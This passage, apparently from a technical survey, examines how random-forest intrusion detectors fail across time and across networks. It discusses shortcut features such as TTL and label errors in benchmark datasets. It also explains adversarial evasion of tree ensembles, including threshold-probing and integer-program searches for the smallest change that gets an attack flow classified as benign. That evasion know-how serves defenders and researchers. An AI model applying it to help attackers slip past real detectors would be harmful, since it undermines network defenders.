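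In all the tests on real traffic, forests lost accuracy over time, but the tests are not independent. They all use recordings from the same archive and labels from MAWILab, where several automatic anomaly detectors vote on what counts as an attack. No person checked the billions of flows, and any flow that MAWILab did not flag counts as normal. The detectors may respond differently as traffic changes, in which case part of the lost accuracy would come from a change in what the labels mean. Schraven and colleagues also report that the number of flagged anomalies per day has declined in recent years.

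Unlike the split by time within each class, which covered ten days of test traffic, these tests also cannot separate the effects of new attacks from those of gradual change in old ones. Forests trained on 2021 traffic classified 2021 traffic as well as forests trained on 2011 traffic classified 2011 traffic, so later traffic was not simply harder to classify. In the two year-long tests, forests largely kept their accuracy when Viegas and colleagues retrained them every week and Horchulhack and colleagues every month.

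## How forests fail when moved to another network

The year-long tests on the MAWI archive evaluated each forest on the same link that supplied its training data. Many operators have few labelled attacks from their own network and would have to train on someone else's traffic. A cross-dataset test measures how well that works by training on one network's traffic and testing on another's.

A forest trained on one network usually works badly on another. In *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (2021), models had an average accuracy of 0.905 on the dataset they trained on and 0.533 on a different one. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a forest reached 95.08% accuracy on the UNSW-NB15 benchmark and 99.79% on TON IoT, a collection of traffic from connected devices, but its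 accuracy dropped sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier tests and concludes that this failure recurs throughout intrusion detection. It happens partly because a forest can score well on the benchmarks without learning much about attacks.

### Time-to-live as a shortcut

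A shortcut feature separates the classes in a dataset for reasons that have nothing to do with the attacks. One example is a packet's time-to-live (TTL), a counter that the sending machine sets to a fixed value and every router on the way lowers by one. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) gives the common starting values as 64 for Linux and Mac, 128 for Windows and 255 for some network hardware. A packet that arrives with a TTL of 61 has probably come from a Linux or Mac machine three hops away. *Toward Trusted Sharing of Network Packet Traces Using Anonymization* (2007) notes that the TTL can be used to identify operating systems and estimate path lengths.

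Researchers often build benchmarks by running attack tools on one group of machines and simulating ordinary users on another. Suppose the ten invented flows from the start had a TTL column. The password guesser uses Linux three hops away, so the four attack flows show 61. The six benign flows come from Windows machines two hops away and show 126. The test "TTL under 93.5" produces two pure groups and lowers the impurity by the full 0.48, against 0.32 for the best test on duration. The tree splits on TTL and stops, with no training errors. On a network where the staff use Macs, the same tree flags all their flows, and it misses any attacker who uses Windows.

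The random choice of features at each node delays this but does not prevent it. Suppose 3 of 38 features depend on TTL and each node considers six features. A node has a 41% chance of drawing at least one of the three, and a path of three nodes has an 80% chance. Most trees will therefore use the shortcut near the top. The out-of-bag error does not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works just as well on records left out of a tree's training sample.

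Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection*, ranked the features of the UNSW-NB15 dataset by three methods, and a feature based on time to live (TTL) came first each time. A forest of 50 trees that used any one of the three TTL-based features had a higher AUC than a forest that used all 38 features. Sarhan and colleagues found no plausible reason why TTL should reveal attacks so well on a real network. They suspect the cause is the layout of the test network, such as where the attacking and victim machines were placed, and call the feature a kind of hidden label.

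With all three features removed, the forest still detected 92% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 0.36%. The remaining features may describe real attack behaviour or contain weaker shortcuts, and a test within one dataset cannot distinguish the two.

### Transfer between UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018

A cross-dataset test needs the same features in both datasets, and the original releases rarely share them. According to *DI-NIDS* (2022), UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 have only six features in common. Atif and Ali therefore used versions in which other researchers had recomputed the same 43 features from the original packets. They removed TTL and other suspect features, which left 29. They then drew 50,000 benign and 50,000 attack flows from each dataset, so that differing attack rates could not affect the comparison, and trained models only to separate attacks from benign traffic.

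The forest was run with four random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. When it trained on UNSW-NB15 and classified the 2018 traffic, its F1 ranged from 0.566 to 0.759. When it trained on the 2018 traffic and classified UNSW-NB15, its F1 ranged from 0.020 to 0.038, which a detector would get if it caught one or two attacks in a hundred.

The higher scores are weaker than they look. A detector that flags every flow has an F1 of 0.667 when half the flows are attacks, and the forest's worst run scored lower. The forest's false positive rate was between 0.37 and 0.49, so it would wrongly flag 371,000 to 485,000 of every million benign flows. Axelsson called for a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would allow ten. The best run caught 84% of the attacks at the lowest of these false positive rates. If attacks made up 1% of real traffic, about 2% of that run's alarms would be genuine.

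The forest's score also varied widely between seeds, while XGBoost scored 0.812 all four times. Atif and Ali attribute the variation to the random choices made in growing the forest's trees. Changing the seed hardly matters on familiar traffic because most trees agree. But many unfamiliar flows may divide the trees almost evenly, and attack tools produce large groups of near-identical flows, so a few changed votes could relabel a whole group. Adding trees should reduce the variation, but the score could settle at the bottom of the range as easily as at the top.

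Atif and Ali suggest that the two directions differ because the datasets contain different kinds of attack. The attacks in the 2018 data are mostly floods and password guessing, which produce unusually large numbers of packets, bytes or connections. A model trained on them may learn little more than that heavy traffic is malicious, and it would then miss the quieter exploits and probes in UNSW-NB15. They did not test this explanation, which would require recall for each type of attack, because they recorded only the totals.

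### Removing the suspect features

Atif and Ali chose their 29 features using XGBoost rather than the forest. They trained a single-split tree on each feature and flagged those whose tree had an F1 above 0.90. They then removed the flagged features in stages, training on UNSW-NB15 and testing on held-out flows from it and on the 2018 traffic.

| Features removed | Features left | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | F1 on the 2018 traffic | 2018 attacks missed |
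|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 97% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 99% |
| TTL, packet lengths, server TCP flags and TCP window sizes | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 13% |

The score on UNSW-NB15 hardly changed, while the score on the new network improved from useless to fair. An operator who had only the UNSW-NB15 test would have no reason to prefer one of the three sets over the others.

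Atif and Ali conclude that the misleading information is spread over many features. They think packet lengths carry both a shortcut and some information that transfers, so removing only the packet lengths did harm. The experiment supports equally well a simpler explanation, that the last three features removed caused most of the damage on their own. A TCP window size is the amount of data a machine offers to receive at once, and its initial value, like TTL, depends on the operating system. No run removed only those three features. No run kept TTL either, so the experiment does not show how much harm TTL did.

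The score of 0.812 is also somewhat optimistic, because Atif and Ali used labelled 2018 traffic to pick the best of the three feature sets. The same 29 features did not help in the other direction, where XGBoost's F1 was 0.073. The forest might not react as XGBoost did, because its random choice of features may make it depend less on any one shortcut.

### Recalibrating a forest on the new network

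An operator with some labelled traffic from the new network could keep the old forest and correct only its probabilities. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, the June 2026 preprint in which a single time cut reduced a forest's macro-F1 to 0.021, also tested this approach. The forest trained on benign flows and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) floods from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then classified two captures from CIC-DDoS2019, a collection of DDoS floods recorded on two days.

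The two datasets use different names for some of the same features. Only 24 column names matched at first, and translating the rest brought the number of shared features to 45.

The preprint reports the Matthews correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for complete disagreement. Without any correction, the correlation was −0.043 on one capture and −0.078 on the other. The forest classified almost all flows as benign, although about 97% were attacks.

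The preprint then fitted a correction to the earliest 1%, 5% or 10% of each capture, without changing the trees, and tested on the rest. The table compares the uncorrected forest with the 10% correction.

| Capture | Correction | Matthews correlation | False positive rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | −0.043 | 0.006 | 0.928 |
| First | 10% of the traffic | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
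| Second | None | −0.078 | 0.008 | 0.906 |
| Second | 10% of the traffic | 0.693 | 0.268 | 0.023 |

The correction repaired the forest's confidence on both captures, but the correlation peaked at 0.26 on the first, with the 5% correction, and at 0.71 on the second, with the 1% correction. Adding labelled traffic beyond those amounts did not help.

A detector can be well calibrated without being able to tell attacks from benign flows. If 97% of the traffic is malicious, a detector that gives every flow a 97% probability of being an attack is perfectly calibrated, but its Matthews correlation is 0. A correction like this one rescales the scores and leaves the flows in much the same order. On the second capture, the forest already ranked most attacks above most benign flows, and only its threshold was wrong. On the first, its ranking was barely better than chance, and moving the threshold could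 not fix that. An operator who looked only at the calibration error would think both forests had recovered.

Even the better result would be hard to use, because a false positive rate of 0.268 means 268,000 false alarms per million benign flows. The 10% corrections also required roughly 210,000 and 117,000 labelled flows, and an operator with that many could train a new forest instead.

The preprint compared each feature's distribution in the two datasets to look for the cause. By a common rule of thumb, 36 of the 45 features had shifted severely, especially packet lengths, packet rates and the gaps between packets. For the length of the shortest packet sent in each flow, the shares of flows below one cut-off differ by 79 percentage points between the datasets. A tree with a threshold near that cut-off would send most flows from one network left and most from the other right. This comparison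 doesn't prove that the shifts caused the failure, because the 2019 captures also contain different kinds of floods from the training data, many of them bounced off other servers.

### The same attacks on two test networks

A forest should have a better chance of transferring between CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which the same institute produced on different networks with many of the same attack tools. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained four kinds of classifier on each. They also used corrected versions of both datasets, and made one of these themselves by recomputing the features from the packets. The table gives Matthews correlations, including those for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple method that separates the classes with a straight boundary.

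| Trained on | Tested on | Forest, same dataset | Forest, other dataset | Single tree, other dataset | LDA, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.997 | 0.260 | 0.308 | 0.326 |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.965 | 0.444 | 0.355 | 0.393 |
| 2017, corrected | 2018, corrected | 0.999 | 0.093 | 0.086 | −0.153 |
| 2018, corrected | 2017, corrected | 0.998 | 0.383 | 0.012 | 0.604 |

The forest beat a single tree in three of the four transfers, twice by a clear margin, but averaging still left its accuracy far below the original level. LDA, the weakest method within each dataset, had the best result of any transfer. Cantone and colleagues think its simplicity kept it from overfitting. Both of the forest's transfers were worse on the corrected versions of the data.

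Much of the failure comes from the attack records. In the corrected 2018 data, the 105,550 flows of SlowHTTPTest, a slow denial-of-service attack, contain only 56 distinct rows. A random split hides this duplication. *NetSentry* (2022) found that this attack and the password-guessing attack on file servers (FTP) had failed when the 2018 traffic was recorded, leaving only packets that open or reset a connection. A model trained on those flows learns to recognise failed connections. This is probably why models trained on the FTP attack in the original 2018 data could not find it in the 2017 data, where the correlation between their predictions and the true labels was below 0.01.

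Another attack, an HTTP flood from the tool LOIC, has a mean packet length of exactly 140.571429 bytes in every flow of the corrected 2018 data, while the values in the 2017 data form three clusters. A few trees can isolate a single value with two thresholds and detect every such flood, but the value is specific to one setting of the tool. Only Slowloris, another slow denial-of-service attack, had similar records on both networks. Its correlation fell by 39% on average between the two kinds of test, compared with 84% for the other attacks.

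Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, repeated the transfer between the original datasets and found the opposite direction easier. The forest's F1 was 0.776 from 2017 to 2018 and 0.459 from 2018 to 2017, whereas Cantone and colleagues measured 0.258 and 0.512. Campos merged some attack classes, discarded many benign flows and tuned the models differently, and such choices evidently matter as much as the networks do. Even from 2017 to 2018, Campos's figures imply that about 11% of benign flows raised false alarms.

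Some transfers do work. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), a detector trained on a network without botnet traffic recognised botnet attacks from other networks with an F1 of 82%. However, the benign test flows came from the detector's own network, so its false positive rate did not change. The test therefore did not measure false alarms on another network's benign traffic, which caused several of the transfers above to fail.

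### Errors in the benchmarks

Mistakes in recording traffic, like those in the 2018 data, are common. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked CIC-IDS2017 from the packets to the final table. They found an error in CICFlowMeter, the program that produced its flow records. Each side of a TCP connection sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished, and the connection closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the original connection's label. These fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset and reach half of the flows in several attack classes. A fragment of an attack looks much like a fragment of a benign connection, so a tree can separate them only by chance details. The 2018 dataset has the same flaw.

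Engelen and colleagues found more problems in the labels. The dataset's producers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker and a victim during the announced attack time. Many such flows carry no data from the attacker, including most of those labelled as two kinds of web attack. Some attack flows also had their source and destination swapped, which could lead the labelling script to mark them as benign. The attack from one denial-of-service tool, Hulk, was ineffective because the tool requested that the server close each connection instead of keeping it open.

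Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows. Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the audit to the 2018 data in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). Cantone and colleagues cite the 2022 totals as 6.67% wrong labels in the 2017 data and 7.53% in the 2018 data, with more than 75% of the records corrupted for some attacks. Voting among the trees cannot correct these errors because they affect whole groups of similar flows.

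*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* also identifies flaws in both the labels and the packet capture, and reports that they significantly affect detection scores. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024), Flood, Engelen and colleagues examined seven highly cited benchmarks by hand and noted that researchers rarely check the decisions behind such data. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the corrected releases of the 2017 and 2018 traffic. Zaro's tests with left-out attack families used corrected releases, so these errors affect them less than they affect most tests.

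Correcting a dataset's labels can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Campos tested models on whole attack campaigns that they had not trained on. The forest's best F1 was 0.519 on the original CIC-IDS2017 data and 0.905 on the corrected data, so errors in the dataset explain some of the apparent weakness of forests on it.

In the same test, the forest did best on the corrected data when its trees had a depth of only three. At a depth of ten, its recall fell from 89% to 67%, although it raised fewer false alarms. Deeper trees probably fit the details of particular campaigns, which the out-of-bag error does not reveal.

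### Which published scores are in doubt

The scores most in doubt are near-perfect results from random splits of these benchmarks. Elmrabit and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.997 for a forest that separates attacks from benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017, and Campos reproduced that score with a random 70/30 split. When whole campaigns were held out, the best F1 for any model was 0.596. The split is not the only cause of the drop, because the second test also limited tree depth, discarded benign training flows and sometimes left out the only campaign that used a given tool. Still, the drop is far too large to treat 0.997 as an estimate of performance on new attacks.

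Campos lists many other results of this kind:

- On CIC-IDS2017, Kurniabudi and colleagues reported over 99% accuracy for a forest, and Sharma and colleagues and Yang and colleagues reported about 99% or more for neural networks. The fragments and wrong labels affect these scores, as do near-copies wherever the split was random.
- On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Farhan and Jasim reported accuracies close to 99% for a neural network. The data have the same kinds of errors, and two of the attacks failed during recording.
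- On UNSW-NB15, Azeroual and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for a single decision tree with a random split, and More and colleagues reported over 98% for standard classifiers. TTL may account for part of these results if the models used it.

For UNSW-NB15, Sarhan and colleagues also cite earlier studies that ranked TTL as the most relevant feature, including those of Zhang and colleagues, with 98.80% accuracy, and Al-Zewairi and colleagues, with 98.99%. The forest that Sarhan and colleagues trained without TTL reached 99.27%, so these figures may well be right for UNSW-NB15, but they may not hold on other networks.

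Holding out whole campaigns does not remove a shortcut that is present in all of them. In Campos's test on UNSW-NB15, a forest that only had to detect attacks kept a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on attacks and on benign flows) of 99.3%. The features that Campos reports removing include only one of the three TTL-based features. If the other two stayed in, the forest could use them to recognise the attacking machines in every campaign. Its balanced accuracy was 38.2% when it had to name the type of attack, for which the sender's identity is less useful.

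## Finding the smallest change that fools a forest

In the cross-dataset tests, forests failed on flows that nobody had altered to fool them. An attacker who knows how a forest works can also search for a small change that makes it classify an attack as benign. Averaging offers little protection because it reduces error over random draws of data, while the attacker chooses the input after the forest is trained.

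A forest with low variance and a low test error can still misclassify an input very close to an attack that it detects. Variance measures how much the forest's predictions vary across possible training sets. Test error is an average over randomly drawn records, so mistakes on flows that never occur in ordinary traffic don't add to it, even though an evader can send those flows.

### Three trees and three hundred trees

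Suppose a forest has three trees with one test each. One tree votes for an attack if the flow lasts under 2.0 seconds, another if it has under 500 bytes, and the last if it has under 10 packets. An attack flow of 1.9 seconds, 480 bytes and 6 packets gets three attack votes. If the same attack lasts 2.1 seconds and uses 510 bytes, only the tree that counts packets still votes for an attack, and the forest classifies the flow as benign. The original vote was unanimous even though the flow's duration and byte count were close to the thresholds.

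Voting helps a little here because the trees test different features. Changing only one feature leaves two attack votes, so the attacker has to change two.

Trees in a real forest overlap much more. Suppose 200 of 300 trees test duration, with thresholds between 1.95 and 2.05 seconds. Stretching the flow from 1.9 to 2.1 seconds changes all 200 votes, enough to outvote the other 100 trees. A thousand more trees grown from the same data would have thresholds in the same range. Averaging makes the vote share fall gradually between 1.95 and 2.05 seconds instead of in one step, but the majority still flips close to 2.0 seconds.

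This overlap is the same tree correlation that sets the variance floor, and it is easy to find in practice. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) tried to select trees from ordinary scikit-learn forests so that no two had nearby thresholds on the same feature. They failed because every pair of trees they examined broke this rule. They attribute this to the trees reusing a few important features and often learning the same thresholds for them.

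A forest can be harder to fool than its individual trees if they split a feature at different thresholds. In an example from the same paper, a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can move it by at most 2 in either direction. Lowering it below 10 fools one tree and raising it above 12 fools another, but no single value does both. The attacker can't reach the third tree's threshold of 17, so at least two of the three trees are always right and the forest's majority vote stays correct.

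Adding trees does not seem to provide this protection by itself. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, grew forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9. They looked for the size of change that would fool each forest on a tenth of the test records it had classified correctly. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little or no effect on that size. Deeper trees made forests easier to fool on the larger and more complex datasets.

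### Four ways to measure a change

The smallest-evasion problem is to find, for a given input x, the closest input x′ that the classifier labels differently. This means minimising d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x), where c is the classifier and d measures distance. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph studied this problem for tree ensembles with four distances in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016).

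Distances need a common scale, since seconds and bytes are not comparable. In the three-tree example, dividing each feature by its threshold gives the flow a duration of 0.95, a byte count of 0.96 and a packet count of 0.6. The smallest change that flips two votes is to raise the duration and byte count to their thresholds of 2.0 seconds and 500 bytes, which are changes of 0.05 and 0.04.

| Distance | Definition | Smallest evasion in the example |
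|---|---|---|
| L₀ | Number of features changed | 2 |
| L₁ | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.09 |
| L₂ | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.064 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.05 |

L₀ distance represents an attacker who can change a few features by any amount, and L∞ distance represents one who can change every feature slightly. A forest can resist one attacker and not the other. L∞ distance also depends on how the features are scaled, so a distance of 0.05 may be a much larger change in practice on one dataset than on another.

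### Why the missing gradient is no defence

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input feature. The attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the input in the direction that raises the score of the wrong class.

A forest has no useful gradient for a gradient-based attack to follow. In the three-tree example, flows of 1.90 and 1.91 seconds get the same votes, so the gradient between them is zero. The output jumps at 2.0 seconds, so the gradient does not exist there.

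The same steps make a forest easy to search by other means. Between two neighbouring thresholds, a feature's exact value does not matter. If the forest contains 50 different thresholds for duration, the attacker needs to check only 51 ranges and can read the thresholds from the trees. Kantchelian and colleagues used this in a fast search for L₀. Each step changes the single feature that moves the forest's score furthest towards the wrong class, and the search repeats this until the label flips. Each step needs only one pass through the trees, because the search abandons any path that would require changing a second feature. The search finds an evasion, though not always the smallest one. It was fast enough to produce more than 11 million altered images while the researchers trained a boosted model.

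Kantchelian and colleagues assumed an evader with full knowledge of the model. Hiding the trees slows the search, but an attacker who can see which flows raise an alarm can still locate thresholds by trial. If a flow raises an alarm at 1 second but not at 3, the attacker can test the midpoint to halve the range, and after ten halvings will know the threshold to within 0.002 seconds.

### A forest as an integer program

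To find the smallest evasion with certainty, Kantchelian and colleagues translated the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for it. The translation has five parts.

1. Each distinct test in the forest becomes a variable that is 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if not.
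2. Each leaf becomes a variable that is 1 if the altered input ends up there.
3. Constraints keep the tests on one feature consistent. A flow under 2 seconds is also under 5 seconds, so the variable for "under 2" cannot be larger than the one for "under 5".
4. Further constraints make exactly one leaf per tree active, and only if the tests on the path to it have the right outcomes.
5. A last constraint requires the sum of the active leaves' values to fall on the wrong side of the decision.

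The search minimises the distance, written as a weighted sum of the test variables. This works because the smallest change that moves a feature into a range of values always stops at the range's nearest edge.

In the three-tree example, let D, B and P be 1 if the flow passes the tests on duration, bytes and packets. Each tree votes for an attack exactly when its variable is 1, so leaf variables are unnecessary. Evasion requires D + B + P ≤ 1, and the L₁ distance is 0.05(1 − D) + 0.04(1 − B) + 0.40(1 − P). This distance is 0.09 for changing duration and bytes, 0.44 for bytes and packets, 0.45 for duration and packets, and 0.49 for all three, so the solver would return the first.

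For a real forest, the solver avoids checking every combination by splitting the problem into parts and discarding a part as soon as it can show that nothing in it beats the best evasion found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no smaller change fools the forest. The method accepts extra constraints, such as requiring a flow to use exactly one transport protocol, although rules for real packets are harder to write down.

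### Why the problem is hard

The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, but solving it can take extremely long. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a tree ensemble give a particular answer. Checking a proposed input is quick, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or show that none exists, for every ensemble.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether any assignment of yes/no variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Suppose there are 13 clauses. The proof builds one tree per clause, which tests that clause's three variables one after another. Only one path breaks the clause, and its leaf is worth −13. Every other leaf is worth 1. If all clauses hold, the trees sum to 13. If even one fails, the sum is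 at most 12 − 13 = −1. An input with a positive sum therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, so a fast method for finding such inputs in any ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The argument also works for a plain voting forest, without unequal leaf values. Each of the 13 trees votes yes when its clause holds, and 12 more trees always vote no. A majority then needs 13 of 25 votes, so every clause must hold.

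Finding the smallest change that fools a single tree is easy, because a program can visit every leaf and measure the change needed to reach it. A forest is harder because its trees test the same features. A forest of 100 trees with 64 leaves each has more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of leaves, and many are impossible because their leaves require contradictory feature values.

This hardness mostly affects the defender, because proving that no small change to a flow fools the forest requires ruling out every such change. An attacker needs only one that works, and quick approximate searches often find it.

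### The 2016 test on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on images of handwritten 2s and 6s, training on 11,876 images and testing on 1,990. Each of an image's 784 pixels is a feature between 0 and 1. The random forest had 80 trees with a depth of up to 22 and misclassified 0.20% of the test images, or about four. The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4 and misclassified 0.25%. The others were two linear classifiers (1.5% error each), a combination of linear classifiers (0.20%), a small neural network (0.25%) and a support vector machine with a curved boundary (0.25%).

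The researchers picked 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model under each of the four distances. The forest and the boosted trees were the easiest to fool under every distance, and negligible changes were enough under L₁ and L₂. The support vector machine appeared the hardest to fool.

The comparison with the linear models is the most reliable part of this result, because the solver found the smallest change that would fool those models and the trees. The linear classifiers made about 30 errors on the test images, several times as many as the forest, but fooling them took larger changes. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the researchers could only use approximate searches, which may have missed smaller changes, so those two models may be easier to fool than they looked.

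The result is also ten years old and concerns images. The researchers chose digits partly because pixels can vary independently, unlike the features of a flow record. They tuned the models for the lowest test error, not for robustness, except for an eighth, boosted model that they retrained on altered images. The test does show that a model with a very low error rate can still be extremely fragile, and later work has not overturned that.

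### What verifiers can prove

Verification is a narrower problem than finding the smallest evasion. A verifier takes one input and a maximum change k, and tries to prove that no change within k alters the prediction. A record is robust at k if the forest classifies it correctly and no change within k alters its prediction. Approximate verifiers are faster but sometimes report a possible evasion where none exists, though their proofs of robustness are still sound.

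Calzavara and colleagues measured robustness under L∞ for ordinary forests of 101 trees, each up to six tests deep. The digits task again used 2s and 6s. The table gives robustness as a percentage of test records, with a range where the verifier ran out of time on some records. For the first three tasks, k was 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. For web spam, k was 25 times smaller because the models would have been too fragile to use under larger changes.

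| Task | Accuracy | Robust, smallest k | Robust, middle k | Robust, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 99 | 94 | 75–79 | 62–72 |
| Clothing, T-shirt or dress | 96 | 91 | 79 | 50–52 |
| Malware | 98 | 88 | 86 | 78 |
| Web spam | 94 | 88 | 85 | 81 |

On the digits, a change of 0.015, less than four of the 255 steps between black and white, could fool the forest on roughly a third of the images. A larger forest was not reliably safer. On the clothing images, a forest of 25 trees of depth 4 was less accurate (93%) but was robust on 60% of the images at the largest k.

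The table gives ranges because the verifier was limited to one second per record. On about 4,200 test digits with the largest k, it left 434 undecided after one second per digit, 190 after a minute, and 166 (4%) after ten minutes. These forests are small compared with those in earlier intrusion detection tests, which had 300 trees of unlimited depth.

Exact solvers reach their limits even sooner when trees are deep. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, applied the 2016 integer program to 10,000 records from each of ten datasets. They had to restrict the forests to 25 trees, up to ten tests deep, but the solver still hit a six-hour limit on six of the datasets, with 61% to 94% of the records unprocessed. For boosted models of 50 shallower trees, it finished all ten datasets, taking between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours per dataset. Gerlach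 and colleagues also found that forests were roughly ten times slower to verify than boosted trees, and that the time rises steeply with both the number and the depth of the trees.

Attackers do not need the proof. Cascioli and colleagues also ran Veritas, a heuristic search that picks one leaf per tree, avoids leaves that contradict each other, and looks for the forest's most confident wrong answer. On forests of 50 trees of depth 10, it took between 1 minute and 3 hours to process 10,000 records, depending on the dataset. The slowest dataset took about a second per record.

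Both methods ran faster when they used earlier successful evasions to choose which features to search. On two of the datasets, fewer than 10% of the features appeared in more than 5% of the successful changes. Searching only about a fifth of the features missed 6.4% of the evasions on average across the experiments, and on forests it was up to 36 times faster. An evader can therefore usually succeed by changing the few features that the trees share.

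Robustness also varies between forests for the same data. Gerlach and colleagues chose a change for each dataset that fooled a tuned forest on about a tenth of its correct answers, then trained new forests and tested them against it. On census records, accuracy under attack fell only from 85% to 84%, but on fraud records it fell from 77% to 10%, far more than the intended loss of about a tenth. A robustness figure measured on one forest therefore can't safely be applied to a newly trained one.

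One way around the hardness is to train forests that are easy to verify. In these forests, thresholds on the same feature in different trees lie more than 2k apart, a rule that ordinary forests broke. Changing a feature by up to k can then cross its thresholds in at most one tree, so a verifier can check each tree separately and add up the smallest changes needed to fool them. Calzavara and colleagues enforced the rule by moving thresholds apart after training. Their verifier gave an answer for every test digit in a total of 129 seconds. Accuracy on the digits stayed at 99%, but on the malware data it fell from 98% to about 88%. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosted trees. For these, the check is fast under L∞ but remains NP-hard under the other distances, because leaves have different values and the attacker has to weigh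 the gain from each against the size of the change it requires.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

Verifying one record at a time cannot cover flows that have not arrived yet, so another line of work examines the whole model. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) studies whether changing a chosen set of features can alter a prediction. An operator could check, for instance, whether any two flows that differ only in duration and byte count get different labels. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is NP-hard even when each tree has only one test. Its improved integer program still handles ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, and it searches for examples that resemble the training data.

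A useful detector will nearly always have at least one such pair, so knowing that one exists doesn't help the operator much. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, therefore measure how much of the input space is affected. The trees' thresholds divide the space into regions where the output is constant, and the method counts the affected regions. In their example, two features with two thresholds each give nine regions, and in two of them a small change to one feature shifts the output by more than a set amount. For larger models, the method estimates the count to within 10% with at least 90% confidence. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the next best tool. The tests used boosted models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, but the method also applies to forests. The count gives every region equal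 weight, regardless of how much traffic falls into it.

Some flips happen where the training data don't suggest a boundary. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) checked 2,200 test records on a published tree ensemble and found small changes that flipped the prediction for 258 of them. For 35 of these, the nearby training records had both labels, so a boundary there was expected. For 137, all the nearby training records had the same label, and for the other 86 there were too few nearby records to judge.

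The paper is mainly about glitches, where a model's output flips and then flips back as one feature increases over a tiny range. In a boosted model for breast cancer, the estimated chance of malignancy dropped sharply and then recovered as one measure of cell shape increased. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. In a detector, a glitch could let an attack pass if its byte count fell within a narrow range, while slightly smaller and larger flows would raise alarms. Detecting glitches is NP-complete for trees of depth 4, but the researchers' tool handled most boosted models of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half.

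All these methods change the numbers in a record directly. A proof that no change within k fools the forest also covers every change within k that an attacker could make through real traffic. An evasion found by a solver is weaker evidence about real attacks, because there may be no sequence of packets that produces that record.

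## What attackers can change in real traffic

A solver that looks for the smallest evasion edits the numbers in a flow record directly, which makes it a feature-space attack. Real attackers send packets, and software they don't control summarizes those packets as a record. A traffic-space attack, also called a problem-space attack, changes the packets, which in turn changes the record. Most studies of evading intrusion detectors use feature-space attacks, as elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*.

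### How packets become a flow record

An attacker runs a program that sends packets from a machine. A router copies the packets to a flow exporter, which computes the features, and the forest classifies the resulting record. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) stress in *What is the Problem Space?* that an ordinary attacker controls only the machine that sends the packets. The router, the exporter and the detector belong to the defender, so an outsider cannot edit the features directly.

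Attackers can change some features more directly than others. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) sort common traffic features by how much control an attacker has over them in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*.

| Attacker's control | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Flow duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Indirect, through the features above | Total packets, total bytes, packets per second |
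| None | Packets and bytes that the victim sends back, protocol, ports |

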